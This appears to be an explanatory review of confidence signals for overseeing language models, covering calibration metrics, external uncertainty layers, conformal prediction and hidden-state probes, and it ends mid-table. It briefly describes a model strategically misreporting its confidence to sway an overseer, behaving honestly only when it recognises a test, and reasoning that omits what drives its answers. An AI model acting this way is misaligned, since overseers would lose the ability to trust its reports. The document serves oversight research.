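# External uncertainty layers and models' self-knowledge as signals for AI oversight

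## What an overseer needs from a confidence signal

Large language models give some wrong answers, and these usually read as smoothly as right ones. People who deploy the models therefore want a confidence signal, which is a number, or sometimes a set of candidate answers, meant to show how likely an output is to be correct. An overseer, who may be a person or a system, uses the signal to decide whether to accept an output, check it or stop it. Researchers disagree about where the signal should come from. Some build it outside the model, using the model's inputs and outputs and a set of cases with known answers. Others get it from the model itself, by reading its internal activity or by asking it how sure it is.

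*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models of eight or nine billion parameters on computing figures from company filings. One of them, Qwen3-8B, answered 69.9% of 6,105 questions correctly, leaving about 1,840 wrong answers. If a firm using the model for this work had time to check only one answer in five, checking at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. Checking the answers that the model itself rated least likely to be true would catch 37%, and checking those that scored lowest on a classifier reading the model's internal activity would catch 45%. Even with the classifier, more than half the errors would go out unchecked.

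In practice, the overseer uses a threshold, accepting every answer that scores above it and checking the rest. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested this on 10,705 answers from a small model, nearly all of them to reading-comprehension questions. The model was right 81% of the time. With a threshold of 0.53 on their best-performing confidence score, 62% of the answers were accepted, and 95% of those were right. Of the answers left for reviewers, 43% were wrong. A stricter target of 97% accuracy among accepted answers would have reduced the share accepted to 38%.

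This arrangement is called selective prediction. The system acts on some cases and abstains on the others, so it handles fewer cases but is more accurate on those it handles. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits the idea to Chow, whose 1957 rule assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention and accepts an answer only when its probability of being right is high enough to justify the risk.

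### Where the signal comes from

An external layer is a component outside the model, fitted on cases with known answers, that turns the model's inputs and outputs into a confidence signal. It needs at least the input and output text. Alves and Vermeersch built one using only this text. A separate program converts the passage, question and answer into vectors, and an ordinary classifier learns from graded examples which combinations tend to be wrong. Some external layers, such as conformal prediction, return a set of answers instead of a number.

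A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes as it generates text. It requires access to those vectors, which in practice means running the model oneself or being its provider. With that access, a probe takes very little extra computation, which Wang puts at one inner product per answer.

The overseer can get a self-report just by asking the model another question. The overseer can ask for a percentage, or show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Wang's comparison used P(True), the probability that the model assigned to "true". Measuring it requires another pass through the model and access to that probability.

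Two other quantities often presented as confidence signals in this literature are better thought of as inputs to one. The first is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. The second is agreement, or how often the model's answers match when it is asked the same question, say, eight times. Neither is the probability that an answer is correct. A low token probability may mean only that the model had several ways to phrase the same fact, and a model can make the same mistake all eight times. In Wang's tests on the larger of two question sets, 15% to 23% of the answers on which all eight resamples agreed were wrong. An external layer can compare both quantities with known outcomes and learn how well they predict correctness.

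Some overseers can't get token probabilities. A user's post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message indicating that the company's reasoning models do not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user of Google's service reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Both reports come from users, not the companies. An overseer without token probabilities has only the model's text and as many repeated samples as the budget allows.

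### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated if its scores match the observed rate of correctness. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right. Brom and Weigang (2026) point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration measures how often answers at a given confidence are right, but doesn't show whether any single answer is right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. Answers are sorted into groups by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the group's share of all answers.

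Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 at 0.9 confidence, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. It gives the other 40 at 0.6 confidence, and 24 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

If this signal instead returned 0.69 for every answer, its ECE would be a perfect 0, because 69 of the 100 answers are right. But it would be useless for choosing which answers to check, because they would all have the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that anyone can push ECE toward zero by predicting the dataset's overall accuracy.

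The constant signal lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The constant signal ties every time, so it gets 0.5. The original signal gets 0.58, which is weak, but an overseer who can check 40 answers and picks the 0.6 group will find 16 of the 31 errors, compared with about 12 in a random 40.

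Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. A post-hoc calibrator, a function fitted after training that maps raw scores to observed rates of correctness, would change 0.9 to 0.75 here and leave 0.6 unchanged. ECE would drop to 0, but AUROC would stay at 0.58 because it depends only on the order of the answers, and no rescaling that keeps that order can improve it.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes both poor calibration and poor separation, but it can still rank a useless signal above an informative one. The original signal scores 0.222 and the constant one 0.214, where lower is better. In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating good groups from bad ones (the resolution), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the original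 signal, that is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. The original signal scores worse than the constant one because its calibration penalty is larger than its resolution credit. Recalibrating it removes the penalty and lowers its score to 0.2085, which is better than the constant signal's.

Real signals can also be better calibrated but worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the model's self-report had an ECE of 0.07 and the probe had 0.22, yet the probe's AUROC was 0.88 against 0.57 for the self-report. At a target of 95% accuracy, an overseer could accept 62% of the answers using the probe and none using the self-report, because the self-report took only eight distinct values and bunched near the overall accuracy. Simple rescaling cut the probe's ECE to 0.006. The self-report came from a model with two billion parameters, so its weakness is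 little evidence of what a larger model could report. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models of up to seven billion parameters. On 842 matched questions, self-report had about half the ECE of agreement between samples, but also half the resolution.

A confidence signal can also be badly calibrated but still somewhat useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open geometry conjectures it thought it could settle and to estimate its probability of settling each one. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average estimate was 0.617, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103, and its ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures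 it rated at 0.75 or higher included four of the nine successes. Because there were so few successes and some of the solved problems shared a method, the AUROC could easily change.

### Budgets and costs

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show that one common decision does not require calibration. Both views can be right because they concern different decisions.

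If the overseer can make only a fixed number of checks, only the order of the answers matters. The overseer checks the least confident answers first, so rescaling the scores without changing their order leads to the same checks. Even then, AUROC is a rough guide. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, it amounts to the average share of errors caught across all budgets from 0% to 100% of answers checked. A budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%, though hardly anyone checks 80% of answers. In one of their tests, on school arithmetic problems, they could not establish a difference in AUROC between a probe and the model's own verdict on its answers, but at a 5% budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. An overseer who knows the budget should ask for the result at that budget.

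Some outputs are not simply right or wrong. A translation can be mostly good. For these, researchers use the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Discard outputs one by one, least confident first, and plot the average quality of what remains. PRR takes the area under that curve, subtracts the area that random discarding would give, and divides by the same difference for an ideal ordering that discards the worst outputs first:

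PRR = (area for the signal − area for random) / (area for ideal − area for random)

A score of 1 means the signal matches the ideal ordering, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it ranks outputs backwards. The 100-answer example scores about 0.18. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) counts only the first half of the curve because discarding more than half of the work is impractical.

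Calibration matters once the overseer has no fixed budget and must decide case by case whether a check is worth its price. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule. Let q be the probability that the answer is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check, and r the chance that an error remains after the check. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q)L on average and checking it costs c + rL, so checking pays when

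q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose an error costs $100, a check costs $10, and 5% of checked answers are still wrong. A checked answer then costs $15 on average, so the overseer should check any answer with confidence below 0.85. In the 100-answer example, the overseer would accept the 60 answers marked 0.9 without checking them. Their true accuracy is 0.75, so each costs $25 on average, and the overseer loses $600 in total compared with checking them. AUROC would not detect this problem, because it measures only how well the confidence scores rank the answers, and the error here is in the scores' values.

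Under this rule, one threshold rarely suits a whole organisation, because L differs from case to case. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that, when the budget is fixed, the order of checking should reflect an error's impact and the resources needed to deal with it, as well as its likelihood.

### Three ways a signal can fail

Some signals were never informative. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100. In one condition, 123 answers were in that range, with an average stated confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were right. The same audit found more spread in Fable 5's stated confidence, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so the defect is in particular models and prompts, not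 in asking for confidence in general. A signal can also be informative on average but fail in the cases that matter most. On the larger question set, when all eight of Wang's resamples agreed on an answer, the best single signal from the model's outputs had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63.

Other signals used to work but no longer do, because the questions or the model changed. Often the threshold fails before the ranking does. When Alves and Vermeersch moved their probe to six new datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. With the threshold left at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, and even the best new threshold could accept only 21% of answers at the 95% target, down from 62%. Part of that drop occurred because the model got fewer of the new questions right. Changing the model can also make a signal less reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared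 signals before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. It found that PRR got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of signal, model and task and better in the other 104, and that the direction of the change could not be predicted from the original model.

Finally, a user can manipulate the signal by writing an input that raises the score. The model itself might also report a false confidence level to influence the overseer, which is called strategic misreporting. Gulati and Wunder state that their results assume nobody is tampering with the questions, the answers, the scores or the review.

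The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An overseer can detect a signal that was never informative by grading a batch of answers, and a stale one by grading a fresh batch, provided the overseer includes some of the high-scoring answers it would normally leave unchecked, as Alves and Vermeersch recommend. Both tests can miss manipulation, because the batch may not contain the hostile input, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could report honestly only during the test.

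## The case for an external layer around the model

Many firms rent the language models they use and can't see the models' weights or training data. In *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020) considered an analyst in this position, who buys a sentiment classifier as an online service and applies it to a kind of text the seller may never have trained it on. They proposed wrapping the service in a second component that estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so that the analyst can reject the most uncertain ones.

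Advocates of external layers make much the same argument about language models. An overseer can grade a few hundred answers, fit the layer on them and learn which answers tend to be wrong, without any theory of how the model works. The overseer also doesn't have to trust the model's reports of its own confidence, because they can be compared with graded outcomes like any other number. An auditor can examine the layer separately from the model, and anyone with new graded answers can test the layer's error rates. One type of layer, conformal prediction, also has a guarantee that holds however good or bad the model is. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calls it "a statistical wrapper yielding assumption-lean guarantees". The guarantee mainly assumes that future cases resemble the graded ones.

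### Rescaling the raw score

The simplest external layer is a post-hoc calibrator. When a model chooses among fixed options, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the top option gets a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67.

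Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before this step:

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.51. The options stay in the same order, so the model's confidence changes but its answer doesn't. To choose T, the overseer tries different values on the calibration set and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability. An overconfident model gets a T above 1. The method needs the logits or the option probabilities.

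Platt scaling works on any single score, including a percentage that the model states in words. It fits two numbers, a and b, in the S-shaped curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

where s is the raw score. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a = 2.31 and b = −0.98 would make the correction, mapping 0.9 to 0.75 and leaving 0.6 where it was.

Isotonic regression does not assume a fixed curve and requires only that a higher score never map to a lower probability. It sorts the calibration cases by score, and wherever a higher-scoring group is less accurate than the group below it, it merges the two and uses their pooled accuracy. If two groups of equal size scored 0.7 and 0.8 but were right 80% and 70% of the time, both would map to 0.75. Isotonic regression can follow a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more graded cases than fitting a fixed curve does, because with only a few it fits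 noise. Merging also creates ties, so the overseer can no longer rank answers within a merged group.

None of these calibrators gives a margin of error. One fitted on 40 answers may return 0.75 with no sign that it's less reliable than one fitted on 40,000. They also use only the score. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that other information about a case might help predict whether the model is wrong.

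### The uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper to use that other information in safety-critical systems, such as cars that read road signs. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) traces errors to the model's own limits, poor inputs and use outside the intended scope.

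To build a wrapper, engineers first list the input-quality factors that the system can measure while running, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A decision tree then splits the cases by simple tests on those factors until each final group, or leaf, holds cases with similar error rates. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the error rate for each leaf comes from data not used to grow the tree. Estimates from the training data would be too optimistic because the splits are fitted to that data. A separate scope check estimates the chance that the system is operating outside its intended scope, for example because its GPS position is outside Germany. The wrapper combines the two estimates into one. A domain expert can read the tree's conditions and object to a branch that makes no sense.

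The wrapper reports an upper bound on each leaf's error rate instead of the observed rate. If a leaf holds 200 calibration cases and the model got all of them right, the bound at 99.9% confidence is still 3.4%, because a model with a true error rate of 3.4% would have about a one in a thousand chance of making no mistakes in 200 independent cases. A leaf with no errors would need roughly 960 cases to lower the bound to 0.72%.

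Groß and colleagues tested the method on 1,307 series of traffic-sign photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign. They added nine kinds of artificial degradation to the images, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, and used historical weather data to keep the combinations realistic. The tree had a maximum depth of eight and at least 200 calibration cases in each leaf. In sequences of ten images, the classifier misread 7.89% of the images. Taking a majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

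The wrapper estimated how likely the vote was to be wrong. A version that used only the current image had a Brier score of 0.0498. When Groß and colleagues added facts about the sequence, such as the share of readings that agreed with the vote, the score improved to 0.0356. For 65.9% of cases, this version estimated the error rate to be no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. They also tried multiplying the error estimates for the separate images, as if the mistakes were independent, but the result was badly overconfident because the same haze or dirt can spoil every image in a sequence.

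The same dependence weakens the wrapper's own bounds. The calibration images came from only 392 series, each reused under 28 weather settings, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would. Jöckel and colleagues may have had the same problem when they wrapped a blood cell classifier, using samples from 100 donors with about 65,000 cell measurements each. They used 99% bounds to derive a range for the share of each cell type in a sample. Some ranges were too narrow, and they suggest this may be because cells from the same sample are not independent. Neither study tested the scope check, because all the data came from within the intended scope.

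It's also unclear how well the approach carries over to language models. Engineers know that fog makes a road sign harder to read, and they can measure fog. For a language model, they would need measurable properties of a prompt that make errors more likely, and those are harder to identify.

### Split conformal prediction

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the error rate of a single answer. In conformal prediction, the overseer instead chooses an error rate, and the layer returns as many candidate answers as are needed to meet it. The "split" version uses calibration cases that are separate from the model's training data.

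1. Choose a nonconformity score, which should be high when an answer fits the question poorly. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, use 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the option.
2. Take n calibration questions with known answers and compute the score of the correct option for each.
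3. Sort these n scores. For a target error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold. This is the prediction set.

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and the target error rate is 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.83, the layer returns every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 0.90, the set contains only that one. If it gives the four options 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the set contains all four.

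To prove this, suppose we also knew the correct answer to the new question and computed its score, giving 20 scores in total. If the 20 questions are exchangeable, shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20 (assuming no ties). The prediction set contains the correct option exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

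This argument doesn't depend on any property of the model. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but the sets would then be nearly useless, because at a 10% error rate the average set would contain about 3.6 of the 4 options.

A small calibration set limits how low an error rate the overseer can usefully set. With 19 graded questions and a 1% target, k would be 20, but there are only 19 calibration scores, so the layer has to return every option. A 1% target needs at least 99 graded questions.

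The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, while an overseer usually draws one set and keeps the threshold computed from it. With 19 independently drawn questions, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold's long-run coverage is below 80%. With 999 questions, coverage will nearly always be within three percentage points of 90%.

### Sets of free-text answers

A model writing free text has no fixed list of options to score. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) build a list by sampling 20 answers to each question. They score each answer partly by how well it agrees with the others and keep those above a calibrated threshold.

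Sometimes all 20 answers are wrong, and no threshold can help. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the lowest error rate any threshold could achieve. If all 20 samples are wrong on 150 of 999 calibration questions, that minimum is about 15%, so an overseer can't get 90% coverage from those samples. In tests on six datasets with five open models, coverage typically met the target when the allowed error rate was above this minimum and fell short when it was below. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less.

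They also removed parts of their scoring formula. Coverage stayed about the same and the size of the sets changed, as the proof predicts. This is good evidence for the advocates' claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score.

The guarantee depends on how answers are graded. Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if a program rates it similar enough to a reference answer, so their 90% means that 90% of sets contain an answer the program would accept. If the program accepts a wrong answer, a set containing that answer still counts toward the 90%.

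### Accepting or withholding a single answer

Many overseers want either a single answer or no answer. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, is the wrong quantity for them because it doesn't measure the error rate among the answers they accept. Suppose 90 of 100 prediction sets contain the correct answer, and the overseer accepts an answer only when it is the only one in its set, which happens 50 times. If all 10 sets that lack the correct answer are among those 50, 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

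Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, directly control the error rate among accepted answers. They start with any uncertainty score and a list of thresholds. For each threshold, they count the calibration answers it would accept and how many of those are wrong, then compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound at 95% confidence is 8.3%. They choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is at or below the target error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that it cannot meet the target.

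On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 11.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 93.7% of its answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. With a 5% target, it accepted 71.6%, and 4.2% of those were wrong. For Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, no threshold qualified for the 5% target in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. In the remaining split, a threshold qualified, but 5.7% of the accepted answers were wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, under which finding no threshold is a success, but an overseer should be wary of a threshold that only just passes.

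Strictly speaking, the proof also doesn't cover the procedure Dong and Shinnou used in their experiments. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the theorem requires a stricter bound for each. They left out this correction, arguing that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. The observed error rates were still mostly below target.

Some targets are out of reach for any method that doesn't withhold a lot of answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the minimum. Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the overseer wants an error rate of 10% among those accepted. In the best case, the layer withholds only wrong answers. It must withhold w of them so that (24 − w)/(100 − w) = 0.10, which gives w = 15.6. In general, with an overall error rate μ and a target α below it, the layer must withhold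 at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all answers. Across five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average error rate on the Natural Questions dataset was 80.4%, so a 10% target would mean withholding at least 78.2% of the answers.

This minimum helps to distinguish a weak model from a weak score. Llama-3.1-8B got 11.5% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so it had to withhold at least 6.8% of its answers to meet a 5% error target. The method Dong and Shinnou used withheld 28.4%. Part of the difference comes from the safety margin in the confidence bound, and the rest comes from the score's inability to rank every wrong answer below every right one. Kotte shows that if the score carries no information, the only rule sure to meet such a target is to withhold everything.

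A score can also rank questions by the wrong property. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates questions that have no answer from questions the model gets wrong. A score for whether a question is answerable barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, no threshold on that score alone could certify a wrong-answer rate below 31%, so the method needs a second threshold on a correctness score.

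### Removing doubtful claims

If two of the ten claims in a long answer are false, discarding the whole answer would waste the other eight. Claim filtering breaks the answer into claims, gives each an uncertainty score and deletes those above a threshold. The usual target is for at least a chosen share of filtered answers to contain no false claims.

The calibration step resembles the one for multiple choice, except that higher scores are better. For each graded answer, Rubashevskii and colleagues record the uncertainty of its least uncertain false claim as the score. Filtering removes all of that answer's false claims only if the threshold is below this score, so the layer takes its threshold from the low end of the list. With 19 graded answers and an 80% target, the threshold is the 16th largest score, which is the 4th smallest. The new answer's score is equally likely to hold any of 20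 ranks, and 16 of those are above the threshold.

The filter can delete many correct claims. With Mistral 7B and an 80% target, the standard method removed about 82% of the correct claims and left an average of 3.66 claims per answer. False claims often had low uncertainty scores, so the threshold had to be very strict to catch them.

Newer models show the same trade-off. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied claim filtering to GPT-6 Luna running as an agent that decides when to search for more evidence. The table shows their results with a 95% target.

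| Dataset | Answers with any claims left | Of those, answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17.23% | 89.14% |
| HotpotQA | 36.47% | 95.23% |
| TriviaQA | 51.20% | 95.56% |

Without filtering, 65.33% of the Natural Questions answers had every claim supported. Filtering raised this to 89% among the answers that still contained text, a large gain in reliability, but it left more than four in five answers empty. The method counts an empty answer as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claim. With empty answers included, about 98% passed, which is above the 95% target that the answers with text missed.

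These figures are rough because Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions per dataset, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing in each split. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the worst answer alone sets the threshold. GPT-6 Luna also judged whether its own claims were supported.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a filter can score well on factuality by returning nothing or something too vague to be wrong. It proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) likewise warns that a filter may meet its target while keeping too few claims to be useful. Deleting claims can also make the text choppy, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* notes that asking a model to smooth it out may bring back false claims.

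### Limits that proponents accept

Coverage is an average over cases. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and the sets always contain the right answer, while the other 20% are hard and the sets contain it half the time. Overall coverage is then 90%, but someone who asks only hard questions gets 50% coverage.

This happens in practice, though less dramatically. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold on Mistral 7B's answers about eight categories of subject, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claim after filtering. The result was 85.60% for inventions but only 73.34% for landmarks. When they calibrated each category separately, both came out at about 80%. Calibrating this way requires knowing in advance which categories matter and having enough graded answers in each. They also trained a small network to adjust the threshold to the prompt without category labels, which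 gave 81.03% for inventions and 79.04% for landmarks. The formal guarantee for this version still covers only the average.

An overseer would ideally have 90% coverage for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that, without further assumptions, this is "impossible to attain in any meaningful sense". Roughly, if inputs can vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains the exact input being assessed. The model could be wrong on that input and its closest neighbours while doing well everywhere else, and no finite set of graded cases would rule this out. A method that guarantees coverage in every such situation has to return sets so large that they are almost uninformative. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result and describes attempts to work around it by accepting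 weaker forms of per-input coverage or adding assumptions about the data.

Even average coverage depends on exchangeability. It can fail when users ask new kinds of questions, when the provider updates the model, or when someone writes inputs to manipulate the score. Variants of the method designed for these situations need extra assumptions or new feedback.

Finally, the guarantee covers how often the layer will fail, but the layer's usefulness depends on the score. With a poor score, the layer produces large sets, abstains often or removes most of an answer's content. One remedy is to look for a better score inside the model. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer of the network changes the model's hidden states as it answers. On Natural Questions, with a four-billion-parameter model, their score had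 an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for a standard score built from token probabilities. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the methods they compared.

They also derive a lower bound on that figure. If the model is right 60% of the time, and the layer lets through half of its answers, including at least 70% of the right ones, then at least 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 84%, of the answers let through are right. The proof treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, so the bound could be too high if that set is small. A firm that rents its model can't compute the score, just as it can't use a probe.

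## The case for reading confidence from the model's hidden states

Advocates of probes hold that a model computes information about its own chance of being right while it reads a question and works on an answer, but that its words distort this information. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, call poorly calibrated self-reports "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, argue that a model's stated confidence reflects its willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. If so, rescaling the stated number corrects the wrong quantity, and an overseer does better to read the hidden states directly. A probe takes little compute and can give a score before the model writes anything.

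### How to build a probe

The overseer starts with questions that have known answers, runs the model on them and marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). For each answer, the overseer also saves a hidden state. A language model processes text through a stack of network layers, typically a few dozen, and each one computes a vector for every token, so the overseer must choose a layer and a token. A common choice is the last token before the answer, because by then the model has processed the question and any reasoning. If h is the saved vector, a linear probe predicts the probability that the answer is right as

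p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.6, −0.4) and b is 0.2. Then w·h is 0.8, adding b gives 1, and p is 0.73. Platt scaling uses the same curve, but with one input instead of many. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, h has 3,584 entries.

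Training sets w and b to minimize the total penalty, which is −log p for each right answer and −log(1 − p) for each wrong one. If 100 answers shared the same hidden state and 70 were right, a prediction of 0.70 would minimize the penalty. Probes therefore tend to be fairly well calibrated without a separate calibrator.

With thousands of weights, a probe can also fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers penalize large weights to limit this, and they test the probe on questions it hasn't seen. If the model answers each question several times, all the answers to a given question must go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe could score well just by recognizing questions from training.

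In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained a separate probe at every eighth layer, using 60% of 1,800 examples in each subject area for training and the other 40% for testing. Kale kept the probe with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data. Picking the layer by its test score would make the probe look better than it is. Across five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, calibration was usually best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers.

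### The forecasting study

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a probe with the model's stated confidence on questions about real events, such as which court would hold a hearing. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had extra training in forecasting, and most prompts included news articles. The model reasoned, then gave a short answer and a probability that the answer was right. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 302 test questions and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the outcome.

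They tried probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning. Each probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens up to that point. The version they chose measures which features of the hidden states vary together across the text and makes a linear prediction from the result. At layer 21, late in the reasoning, it had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence.

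So the probe was better calibrated but ranked the answers no better than the model's own numbers. An overseer with a fixed number of checks would probably have caught about as many errors using either. The stated numbers were nearly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. A simple post-hoc calibrator could learn these corrections, which would probably have closed most of the calibration gap. Sarfati and colleagues don't report that test for forecasts. Their comparison favours the probe because it learned from thousands of graded answers, while the stated numbers were used unadjusted.

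Their results on two general-purpose models are better evidence that a probe can add information beyond stated confidence. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, a gain in ranking that rescaling could not have produced. The advantage remained when they excluded cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055 after a similar exclusion, and the 95% interval included zero. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, as expected.

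The study also tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflects what drives its forecasts. The researchers removed one news article at a time, and the stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. The score from a probe of the hidden states moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Written reasoning can therefore leave out influences that show up in the hidden states. But because the stated probability moved too, this result is more a reason to distrust the model's explanation than its stated probability.

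### Probes against recalibrated self-reports

A fairer test fits both signals to the same graded answers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, using three open models and seven datasets. Before the model answered, each method predicted how often the model would get the question right, and the researchers checked the prediction against 100 sampled answers. They fitted the probe on training questions and used the same kind of data to recalibrate the stated confidence with isotonic regression. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better) on TriviaQA, AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (a hard science exam).

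| Model | Signal | TriviaQA | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Probe | 0.110 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
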